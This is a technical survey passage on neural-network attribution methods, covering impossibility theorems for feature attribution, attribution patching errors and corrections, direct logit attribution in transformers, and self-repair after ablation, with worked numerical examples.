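Bach and colleagues give a less obvious counterexample. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a linear model, which outputs 2. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute contributions gives 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but the second input now appears to raise the output, although it lowers it. Bach and colleagues conclude that a decomposition that preserves the total is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful.

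Ancona and colleagues require the scores for any set of $n$ inputs to sum to the change in output when we zero that set. Completeness requires this only when we zero every input. They prove that none of the methods they study, which include relevance propagation, integrated gradients and zeroing one input at a time, can meet this requirement for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per input can't record how inputs act together.

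They also tested the methods by zeroing random sets of $n$ inputs and correlating the change in output with the summed scores. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every $n$, since each word acted nearly independently. Scores from zeroing one input at a time had the highest correlation for small sets, but it fell as the sets grew. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of the effect wrong.

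### Two impossibility theorems

Some of these failures are unavoidable. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider networks whose output is piecewise linear, as it is with ReLU units. Within each region of the input space, such a network is a linear function. They ask for two properties:

- The scores are the same throughout a region and depend only on that region's weights and bias.
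- The scores and the input together determine the output, or its difference from a baseline. This is a looser form of completeness than a sum.

They prove that no method with one score per input can have both in general. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a bias, so $D$ scores can't distinguish all such functions. This argument assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights, an assumption missing from the proof. The exceptions are linear models, ReLU networks without biases, and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

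Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not the other property. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$ but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. The input with the higher score changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at both points.

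They recommend scoring the biases too. For a ReLU network,

$$y = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial b_k} ,$$

and the input gradients together with the bias terms have both properties. This is the third row of the table on biases, with 5 for A, 2 for B and −2.5 for the biases. It is exact, but it can leave the reader without an answer about the inputs. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the flat stretch from the first section, the formula assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and still nothing to $x$. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret add the bias terms to the pixel scores in a single heatmap. It did better than the methods they compared at finding pixels that could go without changing the output much, but they note that any single map loses the guarantee.

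Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in *PNAS*, start from a question that a user might have. Will the output rise or fall if I raise this input a little, or will it stay the same? Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also "linear", which means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify. They make two further assumptions:

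- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour inside that range, joined to simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when the behaviour inside is itself piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better answers than random guessing. Two small networks with a single input show why:

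$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ReLU}(x), \qquad g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1.5).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. With a baseline of zero, every complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ slightly above 2 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The function $g$ needs only two hidden units, although You et al. suggest that the theorem is unsurprising because it concerns highly nonlinear models.

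The theorem shows that misleading pairs of networks exist, but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image datasets, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted how the network's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image test was especially hard because it treated each pixel as a separate input, and one pixel rarely matters much.

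Keeping the biases separate sacrifices completeness but preserves information about how small changes in the inputs affect the output. For example, $\text{ReLU}(1 - x/2)$ outputs 0.5 at $x = 1$. Gradient times input gives $x$ a score of −0.5, which is correctly negative because raising $x$ lowers the output, and leaves 1 for the bias. If we spread the bias over the inputs so that the scores add up to the output, $x$ gets +0.5, which has the wrong sign.

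Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, we might ask whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five random trials, and no false alarms. For ten inputs that can change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a detection rate over 90% requires about 20,000 runs, and the required runs grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

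## Gradient estimates for earlier layers, tested by replacing activations

Rerunning a network for every test is practical when the inputs are 13 columns of a table, but much less so for hidden units. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion testable neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Researchers therefore estimate most effects from gradients and replace activations only for the few units that look important. This works if the gradient roughly predicts the effect of a replacement.

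### From a weight to a gradient

A unit in the last hidden layer reaches the logit through one weight, so its contribution is $w_j h_j$. A unit further back reaches the logit through many later units, each with its own nonlinear function, and no single weight describes its influence. The derivative of the logit takes the weight's place:

$$C_j = h_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} .$$

This is gradient times activation, which reduces to $w_j h_j$ in the last hidden layer. In a ReLU network, the derivative includes only the paths to the logit whose later units are all active.

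The gradient estimate can be wrong because changing $h_j$ can change which later units are on. Suppose a unit $h$ affects the output only through $y = \text{ReLU}(h - 1)$. At $h = 0$ the later unit is off and the derivative is zero. If we replace $h$ with 4, a value it takes on some other input, $y$ rises from 0 to 3. But the gradient estimate, the change in activation times the derivative, is $4 \times 0 = 0$. If we instead start at $h = 4$ and replace it with 0, the derivative is 1 and the estimate is −4, although $y$ falls by only 3.

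Integrated gradients is accurate in both directions. The derivative is 0 on a quarter of the path and 1 on the rest, so it averages 0.75, and the estimate is $4 \times 0.75 = 3$.

### Contributions inside an image classifier

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply integrated gradients to the hidden layers of ResNet-50. Their method, CODEC, grew out of neuroscientists' work on models of the retina. For each image, they explain the logit of the class that the network ranks first. They move from a baseline image to the real one in ten steps, and at each step multiply the change in every hidden activation by the derivative at that point:

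$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{k} \big( h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)} \big).$$

Apart from the error of using only ten steps, a layer's contributions add up to the difference between the logits for the two images.

All the activations change together along the path, so a contribution isn't the effect of replacing one unit, although Melander and colleagues call it "a direct causal measure". If two units are both needed to switch on a later one, they share the credit, even though removing either would remove the whole effect, as with the mixed unit in the first section. The contributions therefore still need testing by intervention.

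They next add up the contributions over all positions in a feature map, or channel, to get one number per channel for each image. Computing these numbers for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 16 layers took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor. A version that uses a single gradient took 1.3 hours.

At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. Unlike ReLU activations, contributions can be negative, so they can show that a very active channel lowers the logit. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, though this tendency weakened in later layers. Summing a channel's contributions over positions hides these opposing effects.

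### Grouping channels that contribute together

To find channels that often contribute together, Melander and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units. The input is the vector $c$ of channel contributions for one image, with the negative ones set to zero. An encoder turns it into a vector of loadings $z$, most of them zero, and the autoencoder rebuilds the contributions as

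$$\hat c = D z .$$

Each column of $D$ is a "mode", a list of non-negative weights, one per channel. There are three times as many modes as channels. Training minimises the squared difference between $c$ and $\hat c$.

The loadings pass through a sigmoid, and the method sets any below 0.9 to zero, so each mode is effectively on or off. For example, if one mode is $(2, 1, 0)$ and another is $(0, 1, 3)$, an image with both modes on has reconstructed contributions of about $(2, 2, 3)$. The middle channel belongs to both modes, much as hands might help identify both a violin and a hammer. Because the negative contributions are gone, no mode can show which channels count against a class.

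The reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in the contributions, averaged over layers. Autoencoders trained on the activations did about as well, at 84%. In the middle layers, modes built from contributions correlated more strongly with ImageNet classes than modes built from activations did, although neither autoencoder received class labels.

Part of that advantage comes from how contributions are defined. The formula uses the derivative of the predicted class's logit, so a contribution in a middle layer already contains information about the later layers' results, unlike an activation in the same layer.

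### Switching off the channels in a mode

The intervention tests are better evidence. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode whose loadings correlated most with it, then removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. For the black widow spider class, they used the two most correlated modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. In tests on randomly chosen classes, they could eliminate the network's ability to recognize a class by removing fewer channels when they chose the channels using contribution modes instead of activation modes. When they combined all the modes that correlated with dogs and removed the corresponding channels from a late layer, the network could no longer classify dogs, with little effect on other classes.

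They also tried the reverse, keeping only the selected channels. The network then classified images of the chosen class correctly and failed on the others. This is weaker evidence, because a damaged network that labeled every picture "black widow" would get the same result. Counting how often the network gave other pictures that label would show whether this happened.

The most informative comparison came from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. In its main representation of the patches, activation modes correlated more strongly with the classes than contribution modes did. But removing the channels in contribution modes hurt the chosen class more, relative to other classes. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in activation modes hurt other classes more than the chosen one. Channels can therefore correlate strongly with a class without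 supporting its prediction. The effects were weaker overall than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues think this may be because summing contributions over patches doesn't suit a transformer.

### From modes back to pixels

Class activation maps place a hidden position's score on the pixels underneath it, which misled readers of the HiResCAM maps. CODEC instead follows the derivative down to the pixels, but only through the channels in the chosen mode. For pixel $i$ and mode $m$, with $c$ now standing for a channel and $p$ for a position,

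$$A_i = \sum_{c \in m} \sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{c,p}} \, \frac{\partial h_{c,p}}{\partial x_i},$$

and the pixel's score is $A_i x_i$. A pixel can get credit for any hidden position that it affects, however far away that position is on the grid.

Melander and colleagues show two modes from layer 7 that correlate with "violin". The maps seem to highlight features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes.

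The maps are less exact than the contributions behind the modes. To save time, the paper computes them from the derivative at the image itself instead of the ten-step average, so they can miss the same effects as any single gradient. The paper also derives a version whose pixel scores add up to the ten-step contributions, but it takes more computation. For display, the paper removes negative scores, smooths the rest and raises the contrast sevenfold. A direct check would be to cover the wood or the hands and recompute the mode's contribution.

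### Estimating a replacement from one gradient

Researchers who study language models often use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a second prompt instead of with zero. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example in which John and Mary go to a store, John gives a bag to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Copying one activation from one run into the other shows how much that activation matters for choosing the name.

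Let $a$ be the activation in the run we change, $a'$ its value in the other run, and $M$ the measured output, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The true effect and its estimate by attribution patching are

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a} .$$

The activation $a$ can be a single number or a vector, such as the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between words. If $a$ is a vector, the dot product sums the products over its entries. For a unit in a last hidden layer that feeds the logit directly, the estimate $\hat\Delta$ is exact and equals $w_j (h'_j - h_j)$, the unit's contribution measured against another example.

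Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. In Nanda's experiments, the estimates were good for small pieces of the network, such as the outputs of single heads, but bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then confirming them by actually replacing their activations.

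### Poor estimates that still find circuits

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the estimates to search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They scored every connection, or edge, between components and kept those with the largest absolute scores. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks by hand. On two of them, attribution patching separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC, a much slower method that tests edges by actually replacing activations.

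Syed and colleagues then compared the estimates with the true effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fit line for predicting the true effect from the estimate had a slope of 0.531, so they conclude that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

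Edges picked for their high estimates do tend to have true effects smaller than those estimates, but the slope of 0.531 doesn't show that the method doubles effects in general. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$, close to the slope, so the true effects and the estimates must have had almost the same spread. Predicting the estimates from the true effects would give a slope of $0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51$, which would make the estimates look about half as large as they should be.

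The estimates for some edges were clearly too high. The worst overestimates were for edges that start at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. When Syed and colleagues gradually changed the value of such an edge from one value to the other, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change.

A method can estimate effects badly and still find circuits, because it only has to score the circuit's edges above the others. Suppose three of ten edges have true effects of 3, 2 and 1, and the other seven have none. The method estimates 1, 2 and 4 for the three and 0 for the rest. The $R^2$ is only 0.28, but the three highest estimates belong to the right edges. In real networks, too, most edges matter little and get scores near zero. On the task of choosing between two names, only six edges outside the known circuit had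 scores beyond ±0.25.

Errors in the estimates matter more for group scores, which add the estimates up. If the three edges carried three different input groups, the group with the smallest true effect would get the largest score. Success at finding circuits is therefore weak evidence that sums of such estimates measure reliance. That success is also judged against circuits that people identified, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect.

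### Flat regions and cancelling paths

*AtP* describes two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is the flat region from the ReLU example. In a language model, it often occurs in attention, where a softmax decides how much weight each word gets. If a word's weight is already close to 0 or 1, the derivative is nearly zero, but a large replacement can still change the weight a lot. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights with the replaced value and using the gradient only for the layers after that. Doing this for all the affected components takes less compute in total than two extra runs.

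The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true effect. *AtP* reduces this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

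Some choices of output also make every gradient zero. Syed and colleagues give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original run. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum on the original run, where all its derivatives are zero. Attribution patching would then score every component zero, even if replacing that component would change the model's probabilities.

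### Correcting for curvature in later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the replacement. Let $\delta = a' - a$. Expanding the true effect around the original activation gives

$$\Delta = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2} \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One might try to estimate the second term from the curvature of the unit's own activation function. But across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

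Zhang and Wang compute the second term for the whole network with one extra backward pass, which makes the calculation about 2.8 times slower. For large replacements, they split the path into several equal steps and apply the correction at each.

Two small examples, the ReLU unit from before and a GELU unit, show what this can and can't fix. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that many language models use. It is defined as $\text{GELU}(h) = h\,\Phi(h)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

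| | ReLU(h − 1), h from 0 to 4 | GELU(h), h from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient only | 0 | −0.07 |
| With second-order term | 0 | −0.63 |
| Second-order, five steps | 2.4 | 3.01 |

In the ReLU example, the function is flat and has no curvature at the starting point, so the correction adds nothing. In the GELU example, the correction makes the estimate worse because the function curves slightly downwards at −3 before it turns up. Five steps give nearly the right answer for GELU but a less accurate one for ReLU, whose sharp corner violates the smoothness that Zhang and Wang assume.

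They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | With second-order term | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
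| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

For GPT-2 and Llama, five steps removed more than four fifths of the error. For Pythia, a single correction overshot badly, as in the GELU example, and five steps left the error only somewhat below its original level. Errors on factual recall remained large.

Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients along the path of a single replacement converge to the true effect as the number of steps increases, so adding steps should drive the error towards zero. But on the Pythia task, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

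In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all heads, the rank correlation with the true effects hardly changed, going from 0.568 to 0.567. The correction matters mostly for components near the cutoff, where a wrong estimate decides whether someone includes them in a circuit.

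A correction that is large relative to the original estimate can also serve as a warning that the estimate is unreliable. The ratio for this head is 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. The GELU example has a ratio of about 8, so it would be flagged even though the correction fails. The natural next step for a flagged component is to replace its activation and measure the effect.

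The reliability of the estimates also varies between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, and found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects ($r = 0.089$). Attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the true effect was negative.

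### Learning the errors from a few replacements

Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily remove these errors. If the estimate for a head is 0.2 too low on every prompt, the average over 10,000 prompts is also 0.2 too low. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's errors tend to recur across prompts for the same task, and that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign.

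Both patterns make the errors partly predictable. For a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues make 256 actual replacements in a layer, which in Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. They use some of these on a sample of neurons with large, medium and small estimates, then use the sample's median error to correct the estimate for every neuron they haven't measured. They use the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. On three tasks, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the error rose in eight of nine settings when they took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

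To correct averages over many prompts, they measure some effects on a separate set of prompts and add each head's average error there to its average estimate. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models, without replacing any activations on the prompts under study. But on the name task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical of the rest.

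## Word predictions in language models

The hidden units in the last section reached the output through later layers, so we used gradients in place of the missing weights. Transformers also allow a more direct calculation. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes the logits for the next token from the stream's final value. Each component therefore has its own term in each logit, which we can calculate from a single run without derivatives. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

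### Splitting a logit among components

Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be the vectors that the components add at the last position in the text. They are the embedding of the last token, the outputs of the attention heads and the outputs of the MLP layers, which are layers of ordinary hidden units. The final residual stream is their sum, $r = \sum_i C_i$. The model divides $r$ by a normalisation scale $S$, which is proportional to the length of $r$, and multiplies the result by the output weights $w_t$ for token $t$. Leaving out constants,

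$$z_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{S} = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot C_i}{S} .$$

The remaining steps of normalisation are linear, so we can fold them into $w_t$. The scale $S$ is not linear, because it depends on all the components together. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fix $S$ at its value in the actual run, so the terms add up exactly to that run's logit. But if one component's output changed, $S$ would change too, and so would every other term.

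The same calculation works for single neurons. An MLP layer's output is a sum $\sum_j h_j u_j$, where $h_j$ is a neuron's activation and $u_j$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. The neuron's direct contribution is

$$h_j \, \frac{w_t \cdot u_j}{S},$$

which is an activation times a weight, apart from the scale.

As in a classifier, subtracting the logit of token $s$ from that of token $t$ removes effects that all tokens share. Using $w_t - w_s$ in place of $w_t$ gives each component's contribution to this difference. McGrath and colleagues instead subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

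In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) applied the method to 50 small transformers that classify elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, as rank 0 or rank 1 from a sequence of 128 numbers. The rank describes how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are. The second of the two MLP layers had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first and 7.5 times that of individual attention heads.

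Konda then looked at the 512 neurons of that layer in one network. The summed contributions of 20 neurons separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.956, while a new classifier trained on the activations of 20 neurons reached 0.992. The neurons evidently hold some information that the network's output weights don't use well. The contributions are better for judging what the network relies on, because the new classifier measures what someone could learn from the neurons rather than what this network does with them.

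### Splitting a head's contribution by position

An attention head builds its output from other positions in the text. It computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position $j$, multiplies it by an attention weight $\alpha_j$ and adds up the results. If the matrix $W_O$ carries the sum into the residual stream, the head's direct contribution splits into one term per position:

$$\frac{w_t \cdot C}{S} = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \frac{w_t \cdot W_O v_j}{S} .$$

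Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and their values would contribute 3 and −1 at full weight. The two positions then contribute 2.1 and −0.3, for a total of 1.8. Adding up the contributions of all positions in a span of text, over all heads, gives the span's group score. The contributions of the MLP layers at the last position can't be split this way, because these layers compute nonlinear functions of a stream that already combines information from many positions. Those contributions therefore remain unassigned, which in Konda's networks would leave out the largest part of the logit difference.

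The attention weights also depend on the text, so the terms are exact only while those weights stay fixed. Because the weights sum to 1, ignoring one position raises the weights of the others, much as removing one group of image patches raised the scores of the rest in *Sum-of-Parts*.

A more basic problem is that attention heads copy information between positions. In the first layer, the value vector at a position depends only on that token and its place in the text, but in later layers it can also depend on other tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If a later head read from this position, the split would credit everything to "Peace", although the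 prediction depends just as much on "Nobel".

Replacing one word at a time would reveal this. If "Nobel" were replaced with a random word, the prediction "Prize" would lose its support, even though the word at the credited position hadn't changed.

Attention weights alone are an even poorer guide to which positions matter. In the network that Konda studied most closely, one first-layer head gave about 10% of its attention to the 11th number in the sequence, but replacing the activations at that position changed the output by less than 1% of the difference between the two curves. The 31st number got less than 1% of that head's attention, but replacing its activations had the largest effect of any position, 3.4%. This can happen because a value vector can be large where the attention weight is small, and because information can also travel through other heads.

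### Contributions that later layers erase

The copying head in the "Nobel Peace" model does not contribute directly to "Prize", because it only supplies information to the neuron. But if its output were replaced, the model would no longer predict "Prize". Direct logit attribution misses all such indirect effects because it skips the layers between a component and the output.

Path patching can recover such effects. It replaces a component's output in the input to one chosen later component and leaves everything else unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A also affects the output directly, and B amplifies or cancels A's signal.

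When B cancels the signal, A's direct contribution is too large instead of too small. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They used the projection ratio, $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, to measure how much of one vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$. For the output of head 2 in the first layer, the ratio in the residual stream was about 1 after the head wrote to it and remained so through the second layer, but was 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads.

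Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output. To test whether they were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the values these heads read. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on what the early head had written.

They next compared direct contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 texts. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from the early head's output. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect on average. Grouping the early head with that part of the erasing heads' output would give a better estimate of the net effect. For example, if the early head contributes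 2 and the erasure contributes −1.2, the group's score is 0.8.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which the early head seems important. In one, about something in a cupboard, the model completes "either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But in 300 trials where they gave the head unrelated text as input, its contribution hardly changed. The contributions of four other high-scoring heads changed a lot in the same test.

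Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. Their test supports the slightly different claim that the head adds about the same amount regardless of the text. It behaves like the always-on unit in the first section, so subtracting its average contribution over many texts would bring its score close to zero. The researchers recommend a similar approach, averaging over prompts with different correct answers, and advise checking the results with activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so the result shows that erasure can mislead, but not how often.

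### When removing a component changes the others

McGrath and colleagues compared direct contributions with ablation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They calculated each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely token, then replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured how much the logit changed.

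McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to have a larger effect than the layer's direct contribution, since ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, ablation had the smaller effect. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in late layers. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 increased the direct contribution of attention layer 20, and some later MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training, so the effect isn't a side effect of dropout.

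Citing this work, Heimersheim and Nanda report that other components restore about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They also used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

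In a test of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, removing a head often lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct contribution, because the rest of the model compensated. This compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the logit. In Pythia-410M, one head's direct contributions were sizeable but had no clear correlation with the effect of removing it.

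Some of this repair comes from the normalisation scale. Let $S'$ be the scale after ablation and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct contribution at the old scale. If no other component reacts, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big) z + \frac{S}{S'} \, \Delta D .$$

Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, which makes $S'$ smaller than $S$ and scales up everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.3 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been "repaired", although no later component has behaved differently.

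Rushing and Nanda checked the scale for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. They estimate that the scale may account for 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that erase a head's output. The neurons involved vary between prompts.

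Self-repair also makes the backup components hard to find. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small for the task of choosing between two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. This ranking separated the backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the heads instead by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

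Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components follow the same rule whether or not another component has failed, although their name suggests that they switch on only after a failure. The researchers gave four language models pairs of statements that differ in one fact, making one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the model's verdict. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these core neurons. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between the activations for the two statements, and −1 is the activation from the opposite statement.

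At each dose, they measured how much a later component supported the correct verdict, by swapping in that component's value from the other statement. The support was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda .$$

Suppose a component has an own term of 0.5 and $\gamma = -2$. It opposes the verdict by 1.5 in the intact model, but supports it by 0.5 when the core signal is removed and by 2.5 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, even though its switch from opposing to supporting the verdict looks like a backup being activated.

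Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response levels off. The high share of negative slopes is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

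In the cases checked, the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two studies used different models, tasks and components, so both figures could be right.

If this account holds more widely, the intact model contains a sign that ablating the core will have a smaller effect than its score suggests. Suppose the core contributes $4\lambda$ and the later component contributes $0.5 - 2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 when the core signal is intact and 0 when it is removed. Removing the signal lowers their total from 2.5 to 0.5. The drop is only half the core's contribution of 4 because the later component's contribution rises from $-1.5$ to 0.5 when the signal is removed.

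### Patching and ablation measure different things

Patching and ablation could disagree even if no component reacted to the removal of another. Khemais (2026) explains why with a simple model in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*. Component $i$ has level $\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$, and each unit of that level changes the output by $\beta_i$. Copying the component's level from input A into a run on input B changes the output by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B))$. Removing the component from the run on B changes the output by $-\beta_i \alpha_i(B)$. The effect of patching therefore depends on the difference between the component's levels on the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends only on its level on B.

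With $\beta_i = 1$, either effect can be zero while the other is large:

| Level on A | Level on B | Patching A's level into B | Removing the component on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | −4 |

Neither result limits what the other can be. The component in the first row is always on, so ablation makes it look important but patching doesn't detect it. A direct contribution is also measured against zero, and subtracting the contribution on another input turns it into a comparison between the two inputs.

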